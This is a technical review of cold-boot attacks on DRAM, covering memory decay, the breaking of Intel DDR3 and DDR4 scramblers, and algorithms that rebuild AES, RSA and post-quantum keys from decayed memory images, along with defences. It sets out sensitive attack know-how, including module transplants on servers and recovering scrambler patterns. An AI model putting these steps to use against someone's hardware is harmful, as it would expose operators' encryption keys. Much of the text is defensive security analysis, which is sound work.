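Wu, Skipper and Cui (2023) presented *Cryo-Mechanical RAM Content Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems* at a security workshop. A short summary, *Cryo-Mechanical Memory Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems*, reports that the team used this method to recover the encrypted firmware of a Siemens S7-1500, an industrial controller, and that the method could be adapted to DDR4 and DDR5 with more expensive reading hardware.

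The robot's success means that soldering memory in place does not reliably protect it. MITRE's *TID-109*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites the work and lists missing encryption of sensitive data among the related weaknesses. A technician could hardly use the robot unnoticed during a repair, but its separate reader is relevant to servers because a purpose-built reader need not clear the memory when it starts.

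#### The "warm boot" paper

In 2023, Jiang, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent decay at room temperature by keeping the memory powered (*Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs*). They connected laptop DDR4 modules to an external power supply before removing them, then read them in a second machine. They claim a data recovery rate of up to 94% in the abstract, but no figure in their table of ordinary results is above 76%.

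That table gives a "data remaining rate" for six modules, but the paper does not define the term. It could mean the share of charged cells that kept their charge, or the share of all bits that the second machine read correctly. The table below converts the best result for each module to a bit error rate under each meaning, assuming random data.

| Module | Best "data remaining rate" | Error if it is the share of charged cells kept | Error if it is the share of bits read correctly |
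|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 12% | 44% | 88% |
| Micron (both modules) | 24% | 38% | 76% |
| Hynix | 59% | 21% | 41% |
| ATECH | 72% | 14% | 28% |
| TimeTec | 76% | 12% | 24% |

Completely decayed memory that held random data has an error rate of about 50%, so the last column cannot be right for the Samsung and Micron modules. The other reading is possible, and it implies that the Samsung module had lost nearly all its data. If the test data was not random, neither conversion is valid.

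The paper also lacks a control test in which the team moved the same modules without external power, and it omits how long each transfer took. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the power supply helped.

The losses are surprising because, in the retention tests by Liu and colleagues, DDR3 chips that had power but no refresh lost almost nothing in six seconds at 45 °C. Perhaps the transfers took much longer than that, or the second machine disturbed the data as it started. Scrambling, which the paper does not mention, could also have made intact data look wrong.

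In a different test, Jiang and colleagues stored a random string only in bit positions that had consistently kept their values in a module, then repeated the attack. They recovered 94% of the string from a Micron module and 87% from a Samsung one. A real victim's operating system would not confine its keys to those positions, so these figures do not apply to ordinary data. The paper reports no recovery of a key or a file from a normally running system.

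### What carries over to servers

None of the demonstrations described here used a current server. The closest were the 24 GB workstation in the Canadian study and 3mdeb's Supermicro board, from which 3mdeb recovered no usable data. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) discusses physical attacks on the latest server processors, including one that works with DDR5, but these are not cold-boot attacks. Someone may still have carried out a cold-boot attack on a current server. Segerdahl remarked that a well-executed attack leaves few traces, although a server's management controller would probably record the loss of power.

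Since ECC servers clear their memory at start-up, an attacker would most likely have to move the modules to another machine. Halderman and colleagues suggested using a machine without ECC that does not clear its memory. This isn't practical for most current servers because they use registered modules, which ordinary PCs do not accept. Registered modules have an extra chip that relays commands and addresses from the memory controller to the DRAM.

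A machine that accepts registered modules is usually another server or a high-end workstation, and its firmware would normally clear them too. The attacker would therefore need either a purpose-built reader or a machine with modified firmware, so the 2008 team's point that the attack requires no special equipment does not apply to these servers. But a technician could prepare such equipment in advance, and would not have to bring it into the data centre if the modules could be kept cold enough on the way out.

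The number of memory modules also makes the attack harder. A DGX B200 has 32, and an attacker who does not know which one holds a key may have to take them all. Each module would have to stay cold until it was read, and someone would soon notice that all the server's memory was missing.

#### Fragments on each module

Servers usually interleave memory, spreading neighbouring addresses over several modules so that the processor can use the modules in parallel. Processors typically read memory in blocks of 64 bytes, and consecutive blocks may be on different modules, so each module holds only fragments of any larger piece of data. To reassemble the data, an attacker needs all the modules involved and must know how the processor distributed the data among them.

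Interleaving protects small secrets less well than large ones. The key schedule for a 256-bit AES key is 240 bytes long, so it spans four or five blocks, and a single module may hold only one of them. This would hinder the 2008 search method, which looked for complete key schedules. But the 32-byte key can fit within one block, so a defender can't assume that a single stolen module is harmless.

#### Error correction can help the attacker

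ECC makes it harder to attack a server by restarting it, but it may help someone who has moved the modules. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can correct one wrong bit in each 72-bit group. Halderman and colleagues noted that this could make the memory more resistant to decay.

This form of ECC would help an attacker considerably when errors are rare. At the 0.18% error rate of the newest cooled module in the 2008 tests, it would raise the chance that a 256-bit key is recovered without errors from about 63% to about 97%, assuming independent errors. At 10%, fewer than one group in 200 would have few enough errors to correct, so ECC would be almost useless. The attacker also needs a reader that uses the check bits, because a machine without ECC ignores them.

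Even with every module intact and a suitable reader, the attacker may not get readable data, because the processor, which is still in the server, may have scrambled or encrypted everything it wrote to memory.

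## Memory scrambling and how it was undone

Many processors since the DDR3 generation scramble what they write to memory, so a module moved to another machine can read back as noise even when its cells are intact. But engineers introduced scrambling to solve an electrical problem, and researchers have removed it on several generations of Intel desktop and laptop processors.

### Why memory controllers scramble data

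As Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues explain in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017), older processors wrote data to DDR and DDR2 memory unchanged. Programs write a lot of repetitive data, such as long runs of zeros. On a fast connection, this can make many wires switch at once, or in a regular rhythm that concentrates electrical energy at certain frequencies. The resulting swings in current disturb the power supply and can corrupt the signals. Mixing the data with a pseudorandom pattern makes each wire change about half the time, whatever the program writes.

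A pattern that is the same on every machine would do this job as well as a secret one, but later Intel processors generate the pattern from a new random number, the seed, when the machine starts up. Yitbarek and colleagues suspect that Intel added this as a first defence against cold-boot attacks. They quote a 2012 Intel data sheet for the Atom S1200, a small server processor, which lists "to encrypt/protect the contents of memory" among the scrambler's purposes.

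### Why a repeating pattern fails

The scrambler combines data and pattern with the operation "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. It works on blocks of 64 bytes:

stored block = data XOR pattern(address, seed)

Applying the same pattern a second time restores the data, so the memory controller uses the same operation for writing and reading. On DDR3, the pattern comes from a linear-feedback shift register (LFSR), a row of bits that shifts by one place at each step and fills the empty place with the XOR of some of its bits. According to Intel publications summarised in Henke's master's thesis *Attack on DDR4 Memory Scrambling* (2020), the DDR3 registers are 16 bits long and start from part of the address, and the circuit repeats each 16-bit output four times to cover the 64 data wires.

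XOR would hide the data perfectly if the pattern were truly random and the controller never reused it. A scrambler has far fewer patterns than the memory has blocks, however, so many blocks share a pattern. This example shows one byte from each of two blocks with the same pattern:

| | Data | Pattern | Stored in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block | 0000 0000 | 1010 0111 | 1010 0111 |
| Block with a secret | 0100 1011 | 1010 0111 | 1110 1100 |

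XOR with zero changes nothing, so the empty block contains the pattern itself. Anyone who guesses that the block is empty can XOR the two stored bytes and get the secret, 0100 1011. Other known data also works, since XORing it with its stored version yields the pattern. Zeros are the most useful because they are more common in memory than most other values, as Yitbarek and colleagues note.

One wrong bit in the stored block becomes exactly one wrong bit in the recovered data, so scrambling doesn't make decay more damaging. Scrambling also makes the stored data look random, even when a program has written only zeros, so about half the cells start out charged.

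### The DDR3 scrambler

Intel's DDR3 scrambler used only 16 patterns for each memory channel (a separate connection between the processor and one or more modules). Bauer and colleagues discovered this by examining memory that had decayed completely. According to Henke, they did not know the ground state of the cells, but it was the same each time they started the machine. XORing two memory images from different start-ups therefore cancelled the ground state and left only the difference between the two sets of patterns. That difference repeated every 64 bytes.

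It repeats because an LFSR is linear. In simplified form, each pattern is the XOR of one part that depends on the address, *A*, and another that depends on the seed, *S*. If someone restarts the machine and reads the old data through the scrambler with a new seed, the controller applies a second pattern on top of the first:

data XOR *A* XOR *S*(old) XOR *A* XOR *S*(new) = data XOR *S*(old) XOR *S*(new)

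The address part cancels, leaving the same pattern for every block in the channel. The second scrambling therefore reduces the number of unknown patterns the attacker must find from 16 to one.

Bauer and colleagues needed at most 128 bytes of known data to recover a complete memory image, which would correspond to one 64-byte block for each of two channels. They then used mathematical relationships within the pattern to reduce this to at most 50 bytes for a dual-channel system. An attacker would almost certainly find that much known data in a running computer's memory.

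This probably explains why Gruhn and Müller could not reproduce the cold-boot attack on any of their five DDR3 configurations in 2013. Yitbarek and colleagues count theirs among the failed attempts on scrambled memory. They also cite a 2015 study by Lindenlauf, Höfken and Schuba, who succeeded on DDR3 machines without scrambling, so the DDR3 cells were not the obstacle. Gruhn also co-wrote the 2016 paper that solved the problem. This evidence does not prove that scrambling caused the failure on each of the five configurations.

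### The DDR4 scrambler

Intel redesigned the scrambler for its sixth-generation Core processors (Skylake), which it launched in 2015 with support for DDR4. Yitbarek and colleagues analysed two of these processors, an i5-6400 and an i5-6600K. To see the scrambling patterns directly, they filled a memory module with zeros on a machine with scrambling turned off, chilled it and moved it to a machine with scrambling turned on. When the second machine read the module, it descrambled the zeros, and the output was its own scrambling patterns. The team called this a reverse cold-boot attack. Henke later examined two newer processors, an i5-8600K and an i7-8700.

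| | Intel DDR3 | Skylake, DDR4 | i5-8600K, DDR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different 64-byte patterns | 16 per channel | 4,096 per channel | 2,048 |
| Old data read with a new seed | One pattern covers everything | Many patterns remain | Many patterns remain |
| When the seed changes | At each restart | At each restart, except with some manufacturers' firmware | Only after the power has been off |

The cancellation that broke DDR3 scrambling no longer worked, and 4,096 patterns were too many to find just by looking for the most frequent blocks. But an 8 GB module has about 134 million blocks, so if it fills one channel, each pattern still covers about 33,000 of them.

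In every pattern, certain pairs of bytes also had fixed XOR relationships to other pairs, which ordinary data rarely satisfies by chance. Yitbarek and colleagues used this to identify the blocks in a scrambled image that had originally contained only zeros, each of which revealed a pattern. Even on a heavily loaded system, they found all the patterns in less than 16 MB of the image. For a single channel, 16 MB contains about 64 blocks per pattern, and only one of those has to have contained only zeros.

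They then recovered the master keys of a disk volume encrypted with VeraCrypt, a program derived from TrueCrypt, on a Linux machine. To do this, they chilled a DDR4 module and moved it to a second machine with scrambling turned off. They recognised the AES keys by their key schedules, but one schedule can extend over four blocks, and trying every combination of four patterns would have taken 2^48 attempts. They tested each block separately instead, because any block from the middle of a key schedule contains enough of it to be recognisable.

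The search took just over 21 hours for an 8 GB image on an eight-core Xeon D-1541. At that speed, searching the 2 TB of main memory in a DGX B300 would take about seven months, or a little over two days if split across a hundred of the Xeon machines. An attacker can run the search anywhere, at any time after copying the memory, so it doesn't add to the time a technician needs at the server.

Yitbarek and colleagues state that the second machine can have scrambling turned on, but its processor must be of the same generation as the victim's because different generations distribute addresses differently over the channels and chips. They report no success rate, and their test machines were notebooks and a desktop.

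#### Chilled DDR3 and DDR4 modules

The same team measured how long newer memory keeps its data, using five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules. At normal operating temperature, the modules lost a significant part of their data within 3 seconds. The researchers then cooled them to about −25 °C with ordinary duster spray, unplugged them from a live system and moved them to another machine in about 5 seconds. The modules kept 90% to 99% of their charge. If this range is the share of charged cells that survived, the error rate on scrambled data was between 0.5% and 5%.

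One of the DDR3 modules leaked faster than both DDR4 modules, so a newer generation isn't necessarily worse at holding data. The researchers expected DRAM to remain vulnerable, because manufacturers cannot shrink the capacitors much further without making the memory unreliable or having to refresh it more often.

These losses are much higher than in the 2008 tests at −50 °C, but consistent with the rapid losses 3mdeb measured in DDR4 and DDR5. At the temperature rates given earlier, 5 seconds at −25 °C are equivalent to 0.25 to 0.6 seconds at 18 °C.

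At a 1% error rate, a 256-bit key would have only about an 8% chance of surviving without a wrong bit, so the team's search accepted near matches. Errors in the patterns mattered less because each pattern appeared many times in the image and the team could compare the copies.

These modules were already cold when they lost power and went without it for only about 5 seconds, unlike modules removed under the official repair procedure for a DGX server. Yitbarek and colleagues warned that cooling would be unnecessary for another kind of module, which fits DDR4 sockets but keeps its data permanently without power. Operators who use such modules can't rely on the data decaying after power is removed.

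#### A scrambler that nobody has fully explained

Henke confirmed that the newer processors also combine data and pattern by XOR, but tried and failed to work out how they generate the patterns. Each 64-byte pattern contained linear relationships, but Henke found no LFSR that produced the patterns and no formula that linked them to the address.

An attacker doesn't need that formula. Yitbarek and colleagues recovered the keys without it by reading the patterns from empty blocks. Keeping the design secret mainly makes it harder for defenders to judge how weak it is.

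Henke's finding about the seed matters for the simpler attacks, in which the attacker only restarts the machine or briefly cuts its power. A machine that keeps its seed through a restart descrambles the old data itself, so the attacker never notices the scrambling. But if the seed changes when the power goes off, the same data looks like noise after even a brief cut, as may have happened on 3mdeb's DDR5 desktop.

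### A stronger scrambler or real encryption

In 2025, Kumar, Nanote and colleagues proposed a replacement for the DDR3 scrambler in *Robust LFSR-based Scrambling to Mitigate Stencil Attack on Main Memory*. "Stencil attack" is their name for the method of Bauer and colleagues. In this design, the address and the seed also determine which bits of the register feed back into it. The feedback therefore varies by address and changes after each start-up, so the address part no longer cancels when someone reads old data with a new seed.

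The team simulated the design with a software model of a small 64-megabit memory chip and calculated the space it would need on a reconfigurable chip. It needed 252 logic tables and 256 registers, compared with 243 and 256 for Intel's scrambler and 395 and 1,448 for AES encryption. The team mentions experiments on a DDR3 memory system in one passage, but when describing the tests, it leaves testing on real memory to future work. The team argues that the design would also suit DDR4 and DDR5, but did not test it on either.

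Kumar and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their claim of security comparable to AES. They scrambled a photograph and measured how much the result still had in common with the original. The correlation was 0.0010 for their design and 0.0036 for Intel's scrambler. Bauer and colleagues had already broken Intel's scrambler, yet it nearly passed this test, so a low correlation is weak evidence that the new design is secure.

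Their calculation of the attacker's effort also counts only blind guessing, whereas the attacks on DDR3 and DDR4 used known data. Anyone who knows 2*n* consecutive output bits of an *n*-bit LFSR can use a standard method to calculate its contents and feedback connections. For a 32-bit register, the largest the team tested, that takes only eight bytes of output. The feedback connections come from the XOR of the address and the seed, so one empty block at a known address should also reveal much of the seed.

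Yitbarek and colleagues recommended replacing scramblers with real ciphers. Their proposal still XORs the data with a pattern, but a cipher generates a different pattern for every block from the block's address and a secret key. Knowing the patterns of a million empty blocks would not help an attacker find the next one. Encryption would also solve the electrical problem, because the encrypted data would look random.

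Memory can be encrypted with little or no added delay, because the cipher can generate the pattern while the processor waits for the data, which DDR4 takes at least 12.5 nanoseconds to deliver. In simulated circuits, AES-128 needed 5.4 nanoseconds and ChaCha8, a faster variant of a widely used cipher, needed 9.2. ChaCha8 never delayed a read, and AES-128 added at most 1.3 nanoseconds under the heaviest load. The circuits took up at most about 1% of the processor's area and raised the power consumption of the desktop and server processors by less than 3%.

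Kumar and colleagues assign AES a delay of ten clock cycles, but they took this figure from a basic implementation because AMD had not published the delay of its memory encryption. Their case for a lighter scrambler is therefore strongest for the small embedded devices they had in mind. A server processor can easily accommodate a cipher, and both Intel and AMD have added memory encryption to their products.

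Yitbarek and colleagues propose a design that protects memory from an attacker who has only a single copy of its contents, which is all that a cold-boot attack obtains. It does not protect against someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory over time, because the pattern for each address stays the same until the next start-up.

### Servers and DDR5

Public knowledge of server scramblers is less complete. Intel's DDR4 servers scramble data, and researchers reverse-engineered the scrambling while studying Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. They used modified firmware to turn scrambling off on their test server. Someone with a similar machine could do the same and read a transplanted module without the machine's scrambler adding a second pattern to the data.

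No comparable public analysis of DDR5 scrambling seems to exist. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) concerns DDR5 on recent Xeon server processors, but the researchers it describes targeted encrypted memory, using a circuit between the module and its socket. Their work does not show how many patterns a DDR5 scrambler uses, whether empty blocks reveal them, or when the seed changes.

Operators of DDR5 servers therefore have no published evidence that scrambling would stop a module transplant, and little reason to expect it would, based on DDR3 and DDR4. They should check whether their processors support memory encryption and whether it is turned on, since a server can scramble its memory without encrypting it.

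## Recovering keys from damaged memory

Removing the scrambling recovers the data but leaves the errors that arose while the power was off. Even one wrong bit makes a cipher key useless, though a few do little harm to an email or a picture. Cryptographers have developed methods for correcting such keys, even at error rates that would make ordinary text unreadable. The methods rely on memory cells decaying in a predictable direction and on most programs storing much more than the key itself.

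### Errors that mostly go one way

Halderman and colleagues treat decaying memory as a noisy channel, which in communication theory means one that changes some of the symbols in a message. In a block of cells with ground state 0, each 1 turns into a 0 with probability δ0, and each 0 turns into a 1 with probability δ1. δ0 approaches 100% as the memory spends longer without power, but δ1 stayed below 0.1% in the 2008 tests. In a block with ground state 1, the roles of 0 and 1 are reversed.

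On random data, the loss rate δ0 is about twice the bit error rate. Papers on key recovery usually report the loss rate, while decay measurements report the bit error rate. So a key with "70% corruption" comes from memory in which about 35% of the bits are wrong.

An attacker can estimate the loss rate from the memory image. A key normally has about as many ones as zeros, so if only 35% of the bits in a damaged key are ones, the ground state is 0 and about 30% of the ones have decayed.

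In such a block, a bit that is still 1 was almost certainly 1 originally, but a 0 may have been either. *SAT and Lattice Reduction for Integer Factorization* (2024) describes the result as a key in which the attacker knows only some bits, scattered at random.

### Why guessing fails

Suppose a 256-bit key has as many ones as zeros, and 10% of its ones have decayed. About 12 of the 128 ones are gone, so the image contains 116 ones and 140 zeros. The attacker has to work out which 12 of the 140 zeros used to be ones. The number of possibilities is

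C(140, 12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^16, slightly more than 2^56.

With a simple search program, Halderman and colleagues needed 20 minutes to try a billion candidates. At that speed, this search would take about 2,800 years. A large cluster could finish it much sooner, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the loss rate. At a 30% loss rate, about 38 ones are lost and roughly 2^125 candidates remain, far too many for any computer to try.

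A loss rate of 10% is realistic. Yitbarek and colleagues measured rates of up to 10% when they moved chilled modules to another machine in about 5 seconds.

### DES: fourteen copies of every bit

Programs usually keep a cipher's whole key schedule, the set of its round keys, in memory to save time. The schedule depends only on the key, so it contains the same information several times over.

The simplest case is DES, an obsolete cipher with a 56-bit key. Each of its 16 round keys consists of 48 bits of the original key in a different order, so every key bit appears about 14 times. In coding theory this is a repetition code, which protects a message by sending each bit repeatedly.

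If errors in both directions were equally likely, the attacker would simply take the majority value. In decayed memory, a remaining 1 is much stronger evidence than a 0. The best rule is to decide that the original bit was 0 only if the share of zeros among the copies exceeds

r = [log(1 − δ0) − log δ1] / [log(1 − δ0) + log(1 − δ1) − log δ0 − log δ1].

For δ0 = 10% and δ1 = 0.1%, r is about 0.75, so at least 11 of the 14 copies must be 0 for the original bit to be more likely 0 than 1. If 10 copies are 0 and 4 are 1, the original bit was probably 1. Ten of 14 ones are unlikely to decay to 0, but four of 14 zeros are even less likely to change to 1.

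The chance of getting any of the 56 bits wrong is then less than one in a million. Halderman and colleagues calculate that even when half the 1 bits have decayed, this rule alone recovers the whole key more than 98% of the time.

### AES: testing a key against its schedule

AES, today's standard cipher, has a more complicated key schedule. For a 128-bit key, the schedule consists of 11 round keys of 16 bytes each, and the first round key is the key itself. The program computes each later four-byte word by XORing two earlier words. Before computing the first word of each later round key, it rotates the bytes of one of those two words and replaces each byte using a fixed table.

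Halderman and colleagues found that they could correct the key in four separate slices. Each slice contains four bytes of the first round key, one suitably placed in each word, and the three bytes of the second round key that they determine. A slice therefore has only 2^32 possible values, about four billion, compared with 2^128 for the whole key.

For each slice, the program tries values of the four key bytes, starting with those closest to the image. It computes the other three bytes and then the probability that all seven would have decayed into the bytes in the image. It then ranks the candidates for all four slices, combines the most likely ones into complete keys, expands each key into a full schedule and compares the schedule with the image.

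Wrong keys almost never pass this last test. Changing one bit of the key changes many bits throughout the key schedule, and about half of those differences would require a cell to have flipped away from its ground state, which rarely happens.

The program reconstructed 128-bit keys at a loss rate of 15% in a fraction of a second, and about half of the keys at 30% within 30 seconds. The 2008 paper by Halderman and colleagues gives no success rate at 15%, but *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (Zimerman, Nachmani and Wolf, 2021) puts it at 70%. The 2008 paper also outlines a version for 256-bit keys, without test results.

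#### Longer keys and heavier losses

Later methods use SAT solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The rules of the AES-256 key schedule translate into 217,984 conditions on 1,920 unknown bits. Each 1 that remains in the image adds another condition. Because a few of these 1s may be wrong, some methods use a variant called MAX-SAT, which can violate the conditions taken from the image but not those from the key schedule.

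Zimerman and colleagues added a neural network that first estimates every bit of the schedule, then passes its 30 highest-confidence estimates to the solver as further hints. They tested the method on 600 simulated keys at each loss rate, with δ1 at 0.1% and a solver time limit of one hour per key.

| Loss rate | 2015 method of Tanigaki and Kunihiro | MAX-SAT solver alone | Solver with neural network |
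|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 55% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 52% | 98% | 99% |
| 65% | 22% | 91% | 96% |
| 70% | 6% | 61% | 67% |
| 75% | 0.2% | 9% | 14% |

The paper claims a very large improvement over earlier attacks. Its improvement over the 2015 method is that large, but most of the gain comes from the solver, and the network adds at most about six percentage points.

The next table converts some of the earlier decay measurements into loss rates and compares them with the simulations to show what the decay means for recovering a key. The comparison assumes that recovery is at least as easy at loss rates below 50% as it is at 50%.

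| Memory | Bit error rate | Loss rate | Simulated recovery of an AES-256 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 and DDR4 chilled to about −25 °C, after 5 s | 0.5–5% | 1–10% | Almost certain |
| 4 GB Kingston DDR4 module at room temperature, after 10 s | 6% | 12% | Almost certain |
| Same module, after 30 s | 23% | 46% | Almost certain |
| DDR5 laptop module, best immediate restart after a power cut | 36% | 72% | Between 14% and 67% |
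| 4 GB Kingston module, after 60 s | 46% | 92% | Outside the range of the published results |

In 3mdeb's simulations, a sentence of text was almost unreadable at a bit error rate of 10%. A complete AES-256 key schedule is usually recoverable even at 30%, so a memory image can still yield a usable key when its text is unreadable.

### Finding the key

All these methods start with a damaged key whose position the attacker knows. In a perfect 1 GB image, finding a 128-bit key is easy. If the key starts at a multiple of four bytes, it has at most 2^28 (about 268 million) possible positions, and a program can try the bytes at each one as a key on some encrypted data. If the image contains errors, each position would require its own enormous search for the original key.

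The key schedule also partly solves this problem. Halderman and colleagues wrote a program that starts at each byte of the image and treats the next 176 or 240 bytes as an AES schedule. It calculates what each word should be from the words around it and counts the bits that differ. If the count is low enough, the program lists the key as a candidate.

Searching memory for key schedules works without any knowledge of the encryption software, and it even found schedules that another program had partly overwritten. Shamir and van Someren had earlier proposed looking for areas of memory that appear random, as keys do. But compressed files also appear random, so that test produces many false positives.

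The error model gives a rough idea of when counting mismatches stops being useful. In three quarters of the computed words in an AES-256 schedule, each bit is the XOR of two others. The table shows how often decayed data would break this rule in a block with ground state 0, ignoring the rare flips from 0 to 1.

| Loss rate | Mismatches in a real schedule | Mismatches in equally decayed random data |
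|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 30% | 32% | 49% |
| 50% | 38% | 44% |
| 65% | 34% | 36% |

At a loss rate of 65%, the two differ by only about two percentage points, and a schedule contains just 1,248 such bits, so chance variation is almost as large as the difference. In terabytes of server memory, a vast number of unrelated places would match as well as the real key. An attacker could therefore fail to find an AES key at loss rates where reconstructing it would still succeed. A better statistical test would help somewhat, and an attacker who knows the software well may be able to narrow down where it keeps the key.

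### RSA: rebuilding the key one bit at a time

RSA is one of the two main kinds of key that web servers use to prove their identity. Its public part includes the modulus *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*. Anyone who learns one of the primes can calculate the rest of the private key.

An RSA key is easier to find in decayed memory than an AES key. The server sends its modulus, *N*, to everyone who connects, so an attacker can search for it directly. When Halderman and colleagues searched their Apache machine's memory this way, every match was part of the server's public or private key. A 2,048-bit modulus contains about 1,024 zeros, and in a block with ground state 0 nearly all of them remain zeros. In unrelated random data at a loss rate of 65%, about 180 of those positions would contain ones, so the modulus is easy to distinguish.

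#### A small example

The program reconstructs *p* and *q* from the last binary digit to the first. The digits it has already guessed, together with *N*, determine whether the next digits of *p* and *q* are equal or different. This leaves two of the four possible combinations, and a 1 that survives in the damaged copy of either number often rules out one of them.

In a small example, *N* = 143, with *p* = 11 (1011 in binary) and *q* = 13 (1101). Each prime has lost a 1, and the image contains 0011 and 1001.

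| Digit, from the right | What *N* requires | What the image adds | Possible endings of *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both are 1, since both primes are odd | Nothing new | 1 and 1 |
| Second | The digits differ | *p* has a 1 | 11 and 01 |
| Third | The digits differ | Nothing, both are 0 | 011 and 101, or 111 and 001 |
| Fourth | Equal in the first case, different in the second | *q* has a 1 | 1011 and 1101, or 0111 and 1001 |

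The two remaining candidates are 11 × 13 = 143 and 7 × 9 = 63, so only the first is right. With real keys, the number of candidates can double wherever both digits are 0 in the image. The method works as long as the 1s that survive in the image eliminate wrong candidates about as fast as new candidates appear.

In 2008, Halderman and colleagues reconstructed 2,048-bit keys in a median time of 4.5 seconds at 4% decay and 2.5 minutes at 6%. For 1,024-bit keys at 10% decay, the median was one minute.

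#### Using the whole private key

Besides the two primes, programs normally store the private exponent *d* and two shorter numbers calculated from it, as the standard format specifies. The shorter numbers make the server's computations about four times as fast. *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits* (Heninger and Shacham, 2009) extended the method to all five numbers. At each step, four equations link five unknown digits, one from each number, leaving two of the 32 possible combinations. Known digits from all five numbers, rather than only the primes, can then help eliminate the wrong one.

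"Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits" reports a sharp threshold, based on analysis and experiments. If the attacker knows at least 27% of the key's bits, chosen at random, the number of candidate keys stays manageable, and below that it grows exponentially. When memory decays toward 0, only bits that still read 1 count as known. About half of the key's bits start as 1, so the threshold corresponds to losing 46% of them. At that loss rate, the paper's program recovered a 2,048-bit key in less than a second.

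The attacker needs 42% of the bits with only *p*, *q* and *d*, and 57% with only *p* and *q*. The 57% requirement explains why the 2008 method slowed down so quickly, since it used only the two primes, and just half of their bits are ones even before any decay.

Heninger and Shacham say the 2008 method took several minutes at 12% corruption, but the original paper gives 6%. Perhaps one figure counts all bits and the other only the 1 bits. The improvement is large by either figure.

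The method requires a small public exponent, one of the two numbers in an RSA public key. This requirement rules out few keys in practice. In a collection of certificates from popular web servers, 99.5% used the same small value, 65,537.

#### Errors in both directions

The 2009 method assumes every remaining 1 is correct. If a single 0 has turned into a 1, the program discards the correct key, and a real attack on a 1,024-bit key would probably encounter a few such errors.

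Henecka, May and Meurer's *Correcting Errors in RSA Private Keys* (2010) describes a method that handles flips both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The program extends each candidate key by several digits at a time and keeps it if it differs from the memory image in fewer than a set number of bits. The method works up to an error rate of 23.7%, but it assumes that both kinds of flip are equally likely, which is not true of decaying memory.

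Paterson, Polychroniadou and Sibborn, in *A Coding-Theoretic Approach to Recovering Noisy RSA Keys* (2012), used separate probabilities for bits flipping from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. After each step, their program keeps a fixed number of the likeliest candidates, so its running time and memory use are predictable. It can also handle a key that spans memory blocks with different ground states. To estimate the two error rates, they suggest comparing the damaged copy of *N* stored beside the private key with the real *N*.

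They also calculated the limits of such methods. A channel's capacity is the information that gets through per transmitted bit. The five stored numbers provide five bits for every bit the attacker has to determine, so the capacity must be at least one fifth. With no flips away from the ground state, it falls to one fifth at a loss rate of 66.6%. Beyond that rate, no efficient method of this kind can recover keys reliably. In tests under the same condition, Paterson and colleagues' program recovered 13% of keys at a loss rate of 60% and a few at 63%.

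#### Elliptic-curve keys

Many servers use elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA keys, and these are much shorter and have less redundancy. The literature review in *On recovering block cipher secret keys in the cold boot attack setting* (Banegas and Villanueva-Polanco, 2022) reports that the first attack on keys of this general type worked poorly when there were many errors and required the attacker to know the maximum number of errors in advance. Poettering and Sibborn later did better by exploiting redundant values that two TLS libraries keep in memory. An operator's exposure therefore depends on the software as well as the type of key.

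### Keys for post-quantum cryptography

Large quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so operators are starting to replace both with post-quantum schemes. Researchers have studied cold-boot attacks on several of these schemes.

| Scheme | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NTRU, encryption | Loss rate of 1% to 9% | Recovery possible for one of the formats studied |
| Kyber, key exchange | 1% of bits flipped | 2^43 or 2^70 operations, depending on how the program stores the key |
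| Picnic, signatures | Up to 40% for some parameters | Recovery possible with the help of a quantum computer |
| Falcon and DLP, signatures | Loss rate below 10%, δ1 below 0.1% | Recovery with good probability for all parameters |

Albrecht, Deo and Paterson found in *Cold Boot Attacks on Ring and Module LWE Keys Under the NTT* (2018) that the way a program stores a key can greatly affect how hard it is to recover. Implementations often apply a mathematical transform to a Kyber key before storing it, because this speeds up later calculations, but the transform also adds structure that an attacker can exploit. If the key is stored without the transform, the attack takes about 130 million times as much computation. For New Hope, a related scheme, the attack took a similar amount of computation in both formats.

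For Picnic, Banegas and Villanueva-Polanco used a general method that does not depend on a key schedule. It divides the damaged key into short pieces, ranks the possible values of each piece by likelihood, and combines them into complete keys, starting with the most likely. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, speeds up the last stage. The 40% figure therefore applies to an attacker with a large quantum computer and is of little use for judging today's risk.

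*FrozenTRU* (Kaihara, Tibouchi and Abe, 2026), the most recent of these studies, recovers keys for Falcon and its predecessor DLP. Both schemes store most of the secret key as rounded floating-point numbers, so the mathematical relationships within the key hold only approximately, which makes errors harder to correct. In simulations, the team still recovered complete keys at the error rates in the table. They confirmed the method against Falcon with a real cold-boot attack on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer.

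Kaihara and colleagues also propose storing much less of the signing key in memory, at negligible computing cost, which makes the attack considerably harder.

### Taking away the redundancy

The same defence works for older ciphers. If software recomputes the round keys whenever it needs them, the attacker has only the key itself to work from, and even at a loss rate of 10% must search 2^56 candidates. Halderman and colleagues note that recomputing the round keys slows down encryption, and suggest as a compromise discarding them when the software has not used them for a while.

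"Lest We Remember" describes a stronger way to protect keys that are not currently in use. The program fills a large buffer with random data, computes a hash of it (a short value that changes completely if any bit of the buffer changes) and stores the key XORed with that hash. To recover the key, an attacker has to correct every error in the buffer.

A 4,096-byte buffer contains about 16,400 ones. If 0.1% of them decay, the attacker has to find about 16 changed bits among more than 16,000 zeros, which gives roughly 2^180 possibilities. The drawback is that the program must restore the key to use it, and a busy server uses its disk and TLS keys almost constantly.

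### How server memory may differ from the simulations

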